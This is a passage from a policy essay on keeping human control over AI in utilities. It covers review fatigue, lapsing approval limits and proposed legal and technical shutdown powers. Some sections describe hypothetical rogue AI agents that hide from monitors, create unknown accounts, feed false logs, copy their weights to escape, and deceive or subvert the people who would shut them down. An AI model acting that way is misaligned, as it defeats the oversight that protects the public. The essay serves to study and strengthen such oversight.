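*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that the convincing versions of the argument describe one of two more familiar problems. Either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't pursue what people want, or a few people end up with most of the power. If AI systems are aligned, their owners keep the income, can ask for truthful advice and have strong reasons to avoid being disempowered. On this view, handing decisions to a well-aligned system could even be good.

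This is a reasonable objection to the claim that all of humanity will lose power. It is less useful to a utility, which has to decide how much control to hand over before anyone can show that its AI system is aligned. A town could also lose its ability to run its waterworks by hand while the owners of AI companies grew richer and stayed in charge.

Another argument in the notes is that people can respond to a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better than they do today. That depends on the response remaining practical. Switching off AI systems becomes harder as staff lose practice, which is why Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence the rules.

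Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. People also organise, protest and change their minds, and new technologies have often provoked conflicts that changed how societies used them. He expects AI to provoke similar conflicts, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. A blackout that the public blamed on AI might lead to stricter limits within months. But people can react only to what they notice, and it is hard for outsiders to tell when a reviewer has stopped reading requests.

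In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who proposed limits on training) raises a different kind of objection, that losing relative power is not always a harm. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and that most people don't regret it. For infrastructure, the harm would come from losing the ability to take back control of a service when it fails.

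### How much a person can review

Limits may lapse most often because people come to approve an AI system's actions out of habit, largely because there are too many to review. If a system proposes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to review each, the reviews take about 33 hours, or slightly more than four eight-hour shifts. If the system's role grows until it proposes 20,000 actions a day, the operator needs about 42 shifts.

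| Proposed actions a day | Hours of review | Eight-hour shifts needed | Share that four reviewers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 33 | 4.2 | 96% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 10.4 | 38% |
| 20,000 | 333 | 42 | 10% |

*Calculated at one minute for each action, with no breaks.*

Few utilities would hire 42 reviewers. The original four would more likely check a sample, and nine in ten actions would go ahead without review, even though no one had decided to abolish human approval.

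The operator can improve on a random sample by sending reviewers the riskiest tenth of actions, such as every command that disconnects customers, as long as people, not the AI system, decide which actions are risky.

Reviewers may pay little attention even to the actions they see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with the company's programming agent, which normally asks permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. At one request a minute, a reviewer would reach 50 requests within the first hour.

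If reviewers are this inattentive, adding a second one helps little. Two people who each independently catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together miss about 75% of them.

These figures probably understate how well a control-room engineer would do, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had much less at stake. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing human approval with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

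In Anthropic's data, ordinary users reject only 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Some of those rejections must reflect users' taste rather than any danger in the plan, but people do seem to read plans. A grid operator might check an AI system's actions more carefully by reviewing one well-explained schedule each morning than by reviewing 2,000 separate requests, provided that the system cannot depart from the schedule afterwards.

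### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Most of the good experiments come from medicine and the military, and their results vary widely.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

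In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed a larger share of the bad advice, and the gap is smaller than the 7% suggests. Time pressure made these mistakes worse but not more frequent.

Training may help people resist wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft, then gave them advice and a chance to change their answers. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. But the cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds to the public's 52%, and people who know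 the answer have less reason to follow bad advice. A medical trial described by NEJM Clinician is less encouraging. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given chatbot answers with planted errors scored significantly lower than those given answers without them.

A utility would most want a person to check the hard cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had little confidence. The model had answered 76 of them wrongly, and people who saw its wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

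Some evidence, however, suggests that people don't always rely too heavily on AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either the assistant or unassisted people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which people ignored good AI advice more often than they followed bad advice.

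An expert with a stake in the outcome therefore seems much better than a bored stranger, but still far from reliable. The design of the approval step matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. A utility should expect its engineers to approve more commands if they must write a paragraph to reject one but can approve it by pressing one key.

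People can also become worse at reviewing an AI system's actions as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an AI system proposes ten harmful actions in every 1,000 and reviewers catch 60% of them, so four get through. An improved version proposes only one, but its reviewers have become less careful and catch only 5% of harmful actions, so about one gets through. The service is safer overall, but if the system were deliberately choosing when to attempt a harmful action, that action's chance of approval would have risen from 40% to 95%. Less careful review of a more accurate system may therefore be an acceptable trade when the concern is accidents, but a poor one when the concern is loss of control.

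### Exemptions and lost practice

Users of Claude Code can also write standing rules that let commands run without a permission request. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

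These programmers work on their own computers, and no regulator stops them. An infrastructure operator could gradually loosen its limits in the same way if its own staff grant the exemptions, as they would have done under SB 833's exception for disruptive approvals. Modest exemptions can add up. If every three months a utility exempted 10% of the actions that still needed approval, only 28% of the original actions would need approval after three years (0.9¹²).

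If each exemption expires after a year and staff have to argue for it again on the same terms, the share that needs approval settles at about 71% (1/1.4). This works only if managers reconsider each exemption. If a manager renews them all by habit, the share falls back to 28%.

Manual skill is harder to restore than an approval rule. The best recent measurement of its decline comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall took only months, though this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain part of it.

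Airlines had the same problem earlier. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. Pilots still take off and land regularly, but a grid operator whose AI system works well might go years without balancing the load by hand.

### How far operators have handed over control

For decades, conventional control programs have adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds without a person approving each change. These programs follow fixed rules that an engineer can read, so the important change would come from replacing them with systems that learn, or from giving AI the larger decisions that people still make.

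Most utilities do not seem to have gone that far. New York has the best recent evidence, because its Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on September 17, 2026. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the state's utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, inspect equipment, analyse drone images of vegetation, and serve customers. Nearly all of this is advice or analysis. The international survey of grid operators described earlier had similar results.

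Utilities are cautious about AI partly because they distrust it. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used or why it acted as it did. That is a good reason to wait, but it will weaken as suppliers improve their products, even if nobody has built a fallback by then.

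Governments are also encouraging operators to go further. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Real-time support is still advice, though an operator with seconds to decide may have little choice but to take it.

Food companies publish less about this, and they routinely give software more freedom. In 2017, the British supermarket chain Morrisons adopted machine-learning software to automate restocking orders for its stores. It would be impractical for a person to approve every order. Each one has little effect, but together they determine what people in a town can buy.

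These sources show that most utilities still have time to decide which limits to keep. They can't show that limits are lapsing, because none of them reports how many actions AI systems take without approval or how that number has changed.

### Restrictions that have lasted

Some costly safety restrictions have survived for decades. US airlines must have at least two pilots on the flight deck, although dropping the second would save a salary. Manufacturers and airlines have pressed for flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody had adequately shown this to be as safe as flying with two.

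That decision suggests why the rule has lasted. People who want to relax it have to prove to an outside regulator that the change is safe. Pilots' unions have the expertise and the motive to object. Compliance is also easy to check, since an inspector only has to count the pilots.

The rule has changed over time, though. Airliners once carried a flight engineer alongside the pilots, but manufacturers eliminated that job as automation improved. Flying became safer over the same period, so reducing the human role is not always a failure.

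Nuclear power stations rely more on licensing and practice to maintain operators' skills. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each person who operates a reactor's controls. Operators train on simulators, take an operating test every year and sit a written examination every two years. The plant's owner can't let these skills fade, because it may not run the reactor without licensed staff. Water companies don't have to pass a similar test to prove that their staff can work the pumps without AI.

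The US military has kept its two-person rule for nuclear weapons for more than half a century. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and both people must know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised step. The military screens the people involved, inspects its units and can end a career over a breach. Even so, in August 2007 an Air Force bomber carried six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake after several teams had skipped required checks, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The Air Force relieved several commanders and tightened its procedures, so the rule survived, but people had failed to follow it out of habit, even under some of the strictest discipline anywhere.

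Commercial pressure has also weakened aviation safety. Boeing was competing with Airbus when it developed the 737 Max, and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. The FAA still had to certify the aircraft, but it had delegated much of that work to Boeing's own employees, which made the scrutiny less independent. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software reacted to faulty sensor data, and 346 people died.

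These examples were hand-picked, and restrictions that disappeared without an accident are much harder to find, so the examples don't show what share of limits survive. They weaken the claim that competition always erodes limits, and they suggest what an AI limit would need: someone outside the company who can refuse an exemption, staff whose licences depend on keeping their skills, and an owner who pays when the limit fails. Montana's legislature instead dropped its shutdown and fallback duties.

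### Records that would settle the question

Operators could publish how often their staff override an AI system, but that rate is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers reject 1% of requests, the system may make few bad requests, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. Airports test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and counting how many the screeners catch. A utility could similarly test its reviewers by planting harmful requests whose commands can't reach the equipment. If staff rejected 60 of 100 planted requests, their true rejection rate for such requests would probably be between 50% and 70%.

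Counting exemptions would show whether they are accumulating. The count should include each exemption's expiry date and the number of actions it covers, since one broad exemption can matter more than 50 narrow ones. Regular drills without AI, some unannounced, would show how much of the service the staff can still run by hand.

| Record | Sign that people are keeping the limit | Sign that it is lapsing |
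|---|---|---|
| Planted harmful requests | Staff reject a steady share as requests increase | The share falls from year to year |
| Exemptions in force | Many expire, and outsiders refuse some renewals | The number of exempt actions only grows |
| Drills without AI | Staff keep running the same share of the load | The share falls, or managers postpone the drills |

Several years of such records from many operators would test both sides. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the signs in the last column will appear first where competition is strongest. If the records stayed steady while AI took on more work, even at companies with aggressive rivals, their argument would be much weaker for infrastructure.

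New York could start collecting override rates, exemptions and drill results by expanding an existing order. The order gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI and disclose their policies, and *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) says they will then report twice a year. A list of uses doesn't show whether anyone still checks the AI, so the commission would have to add those three items to the form. Food distributors, which the order does not cover, would need a similar requirement.

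## Whether a system can be shut down once it has access

If a utility's reviewers stop reading requests and its staff forget how to run the plant by hand, the remaining protection is to take away the AI system's access. Usually the utility can do this itself by revoking a password or unplugging a server. This is harder if the utility can't manage without the system, if the company that runs the model refuses to help, or if the system is running elsewhere. For those cases, some legislators want to authorize shutdown orders, which are legally binding instructions to stop or restrict an AI system or to cut off its computing or power.

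### The case for a legal power

The US government took two frontier models out of use in June 2026 without a law designed for the purpose. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier, and from the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after the company had trained a filter to block a known way around the model's safeguards.

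Supporters of a shutdown power can point out that the order worked. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue, but Anthropic gave up its newest product under an order it disputed. Shutting down Fable 5 was unusually easy, though, because few customers could have built anything important on it in three days. It would be much harder to withdraw a model that had balanced power grids for three years.

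The episode is also a good reason to write a proper law. The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis, and it disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

No law requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement, though those voters might not accept a blackout if a shutdown caused one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network supports the bill, arguing that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. A utility might prefer a supplier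 that can prove its off switch works.

Perez also had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for information and economic harms was mostly the legal authority to act. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical means. These findings are rough because they rest on language models' judgments about what might have happened, but they suggest that a law for infrastructure should specify who may order a stop and require companies to build a way to carry it out.

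### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would do both. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he would have to introduce it again, though by then he will be one of the leaders setting a Democratic House's agenda.

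The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour (an invented price), that would be 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about 104 days. If the price halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before reaching the threshold. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

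To be covered, a company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out new models. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025, the year that would count. A regulator might add up the revenue from all of a company's large models. But the text refers to revenue from "such technology", and a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong incentive to argue that this means only the system in question.

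Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Any of the following counts, if it happens outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
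- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or gaining access to its own weights.

When writing the detailed rules, the department must consider a graduated response to a credible risk of such an incident. The company might first slow the model down or disable one of its abilities, then suspend it, and finally shut it down. It could also move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version would help after a bad update unless it had the same fault.

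The department can use the emergency power once it has consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and decided that a covered incident has occurred. It may then order proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify the company's compliance.

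A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but it has to obey the order in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. But a model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns more each day than the maximum fine, so its owner could pay the fine and keep the model running. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat to the largest companies.

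### What the bill would miss

The department can't use the emergency power until an incident has occurred. That may still be early enough to prevent harm, because a model hiding an action from its monitors counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt. But someone has to discover the concealment first.

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors cite as a reason for passing it, because the attack began in a structured test. The bill excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and a lawyer could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached someone else's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the exclusion might still cover the attack. The exclusion was not a response to the attack, since Lieu's published text is dated July 13,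 eight days before OpenAI disclosed it. Developers need some exclusion, or they would have a reason to avoid difficult tests. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a system affects outside computers.

The bill also works better for hosted models than for downloaded ones. A developer can cut off a utility that uses its model over the internet, but may have no way to stop a copy that the utility has downloaded and runs itself. The utility is not a covered company unless it sells access to the model and earns enough from it. The utility can still turn off its own servers, so this gap matters more when whoever runs the copy is unwilling to shut it down.

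Finally, the department must consider the risk that its measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. This requirement is sensible, but it could protect the AI systems that people depend on most from being shut down. Suppose 20 utilities like the one in the earlier example use the same model. If staff at each can run only 70% of the load by hand, shutting the model down costs the utilities $3.6 billion in total. If staff can run 95%, it costs $600 million. The department would be much less willing to act in the first case, so an AI system would be safer from shutdown the more completely it had replaced the staff.

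Requiring utilities to keep working backups would reduce this problem, but the bill puts its duties on the AI company. That company can bring back an older model, but it can't ensure that a utility's engineers stay in practice. Montana's legislature deleted the clause that would have put such a duty on operators.

### Proposals in Britain and California

British peers called on their government in September 2026 to take emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Antipov (2026), in *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ* ("Britain wants a red button for AI"), describes switching off a whole data centre as the extreme case. That would stop copies of a model that its developer doesn't control, which would be difficult under H.R. 9917, but it would also cut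 off the data centre's other customers.

The British government has sought different powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In August it proposed letting a senior minister order companies in sectors including energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier on national security grounds, or to disable or remove equipment they had already installed. Martin (2026) notes in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers could do this without naming the supplier. If the power covers AI products, it could be more useful for infrastructure than a data centre switch, because a minister could order a waterworks to disconnect an AI system wherever the model was running. The waterworks would still need another way to run its pumps.

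In October the government tabled another amendment to the same bill, to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. These measures were still proposals in late October.

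California came closest to a shutdown law with Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It would also have put a similar duty on companies that rent out large computing clusters, so that someone other than the developer could stop a customer's model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. SB 53, a narrower law that California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but doesn't give officials the power to stop a model.

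### Six ways to stop a system

An order to a developer works only if the developer can carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what US authorities could do if the developer can't. It arranges the options in six steps, with cutting off the electricity last because it is the most costly and least precise.

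| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's hardware |
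| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6. Disconnect it from the power grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

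*Adapted from Colgan and colleagues.*

H.R. 9917 deals mainly with the first three rungs. Its emergency orders go to AI companies, and it gives the department no separate power over a data centre operator, internet provider or electric utility. This fits Colgan and colleagues' wider complaint that policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

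Companies are trying to make shutdowns faster. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would avoid the hours that staff might spend arguing about an alert. But if a model runs a power grid, a false alarm could cause an outage unless the procedure first hands control to a backup.

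To show why someone might need the higher rungs, Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model and adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent in rented space in a colocation data centre, which many companies share. The model's developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware, so the third rung fails.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. The second rung fails too, because the agent creates new accounts under the firm's verified billing arrangement and nobody has a complete list of accounts to revoke. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing.

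H.R. 9917 would be hard to apply to this case. The underlying model probably cost enough to qualify, but a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its version. The developer might be covered, but it can't shut down a copy on hardware it doesn't control. The department could require developers to build a remote off switch into every copy they license, but that would help only if neither the customer nor the agent could remove it.

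The rungs may also fail together. A capable system could persuade or deceive the people who would order a shutdown, take over the computers that would carry it out, or falsify the evidence. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat simultaneous failures as something an adversarial system would try to cause, rather than as a coincidence.

People can also fail to shut a system down when no adversary is interfering. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to press, and he later died. With an AI system, the danger would be much harder to see, and pressing the button might black out a city.

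### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues found that if an AI system had to be stopped by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules don't account for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the system could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

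In an obvious national catastrophe, officials might act first and leave the legal questions to the courts. Colgan and colleagues accept that legal obstacles might quickly fall away in such a case, but they are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, such as the agent in their example. A utility manager who gets a call about a customer's suspicious invoices has no obvious duty to cut off a building full of other businesses, and has good reason to fear that they would sue.

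The Brown report identifies five ways a power shutdown order could fail today. One is that officials may not find the right building, because a rogue agent could be running on a few chips in a small, unremarkable facility. Even if investigators trace its internet address to a data centre, they may need the operator's help to identify which customer's servers it is using.

Backup power is also a problem, because operators design data centres to keep running when they lose their grid connection. This happened in two recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite. In July 2024, a voltage disturbance in northern Virginia led 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid at once, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026 data centres dropped 3,000 megawatts within seconds in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. This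 was six times the load of the utility in the earlier example. Grid operators therefore have their own reason to avoid sudden disconnections, and might want to reduce a large site's load in stages.

A site with enough diesel for 48 hours at full load can run much longer if it powers less equipment. If the rogue agent needs only 2% of the load and everything else is off, the same fuel could in theory last 100 days. Generators are less efficient at low loads, so the real figure would be lower, but officials could not count on the site losing power after two days. They would have to stop the generators and batteries as well.

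Disconnecting particular servers would do less harm than cutting power to a whole data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data centre could unplug certain AI chips while the rest of the building keeps its power, and that cameras or inspectors could confirm this. It also recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computing, so that unplugging a whole site does less damage.

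### Texas's rules on large power users

Officials already order data centres off the grid, but to manage power emergencies rather than to shut down AI systems. In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting large power users during grid emergencies, according to Particle News' *states and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for ai data centers*. The law is aimed at new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts.

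This could provide part of a shutdown mechanism, because utilities will need equipment and procedures for cutting off big sites on command. But the legal trigger is a power shortage, so the law would not cover an agent that was stealing from hospitals without straining the grid. The size threshold is also far too high. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so about 7,500 such servers would fit under the 75-megawatt limit.

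More importantly, the rules aim to relieve the grid, which doesn't require data centres to turn off their computers. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An October order let a power distributor direct large customers to backup supplies if necessary (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Both measures free up electricity for other customers, but neither would stop a rogue agent.

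The Texas law solves the easiest part of the problem, which is opening the breaker. Texas could adapt the law by adding an AI emergency as a second trigger, removing the size limit in such emergencies and making the order cover generators.

| Measure | Who has to act | When it applies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | AI company | After a covered incident | In House committee, late November 2026 |
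| British peers' "kill switch" | Government | When a system is dangerous | Proposed in September 2026 |
| British supplier powers | Infrastructure company | When a supplier threatens national security | Proposed in August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Developer or computing provider | Duty to keep a shutdown capability | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Texas SB 6 | Large power user and utility | In a grid emergency | Law since June 2025 |

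### If the system has already spread

A shutdown order has to arrive before the system copies itself to another machine. If its weights take up one terabyte, the time needed to copy them depends mainly on the speed of its connection.

| Outgoing connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
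| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |

*Calculated for a connection running at full speed.*

If a court order takes two days, only the slowest connection in the table is slow enough for the order to arrive before the transfer finishes. An operator can keep the connection that slow by capping in advance how fast an AI system's servers may send data out. A cap of 10 megabits per second would barely affect a system that mostly sends text and short commands. This ordinary access limit could determine whether a later shutdown order is worth issuing.

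An agent that copies its weights to escape also needs chips to run them on. Many agents never hold the weights and instead send requests to a model on the developer's servers, so they stop working when the developer cuts them off. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a power shutdown would probably fail against an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown.

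*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutdown as relatively straightforward technically if the system is confined to data centres, but unclear otherwise. For systems that are not confined, it suggests research on drastic options, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

RAND has looked at the most extreme case, a system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assessed three measures that one government might be able to take quickly and on its own:

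- a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, probably from a nuclear explosion, to disable electronics over a wide area
- a shutdown of the global internet
- a specialised AI tool to fight the rogue system

The first two options could harm the infrastructure people are trying to protect. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also damage power grids, and without the internet many food distributors could not take orders or dispatch lorries. Neither option would reliably reach every copy of the system, since some computers have shielding and others can run offline. The third option does less damage if it works, but people would have to give the tool broad access to other people's computers and trust that they could switch it off afterwards.

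These harms also give leverage to a system that has spread widely. A government that can stop it only by blacking out its own country may decide to tolerate it, as the manager in the utility example did. The earlier rungs are worth money and effort mainly because they keep governments from facing that choice.

### Emergency powers and political abuse

A government that can shut down an AI model can also threaten to do so for political reasons. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) objects that H.R. 9917 would let officials shut down AI technology "on a whim".

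The bill requires an incident before an order can be issued, but it defines an incident loosely. A model has escaped control if it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context". A government agency that disliked the refusals of a model it used could argue that the model had escaped control. The three senior officials involved all serve the president. No judge has to approve an order before it takes effect, and the order has no expiry date.

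The bill's main safeguards are that the response must be proportionate, the company can go to court, and the department must report to Congress. But the bill sets no deadline for that report, and it exempts what companies submit from freedom of information requests. A company could also lose its customers during the months it takes to win its case.

Better rules on restarting a model would help, because a shutdown order with no end date can become a bargaining chip. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system could resume. He proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence behind a stop. Congress could also make each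 order expire after, say, seven days unless a court extended it, and require officials to publish their reasons with only sensitive details removed.

These changes would make the power harder to abuse without slowing the first response. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would offer more protection but bring back the delay that worries Colgan and colleagues. A court could shorten that delay by keeping a judge on call. Someone should also review how a new power would combine with existing ones, since Sahoo and Shenk showed that emergency measures that are safe individually can be dangerous together.

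The switch itself could also cause harm. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), makes this objection in its title. For example, a hacker could forge a shutdown order and disable the AI systems of many utilities at once, perhaps including the ones that defend their networks. The precautions that protect a dam would also apply here: two people should confirm an order through separate channels, and the utilities should be able to run without their AI systems.

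### Drills and laws that would settle the question

Whether a shutdown would work depends largely on how many hours each step takes, which a drill could measure. A data centre operator could set aside a few servers, run a harmless agent on them and give officials only its internet address. The officials would have to find the building, agree to treat the agent as dangerous, obtain an order from a duty judge, and have all of those servers turned off, including any on backup power, while an observer timed each step.

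Suppose officials take 3 hours to find the building, 5 to agree, 20 to obtain the order and 2 to carry it out. The response would take 30 hours, too long to stop an agent that can copy itself in 22. If a new law let officials issue the order themselves, with a court reviewing it the next day, the response would take 10 hours. That would be fast enough to stop this agent, but not one with a faster connection that could copy itself in less than 10 hours. Further drills should be held at night, with an important contact unreachable and with false logs, because a real adversary would choose bad conditions.

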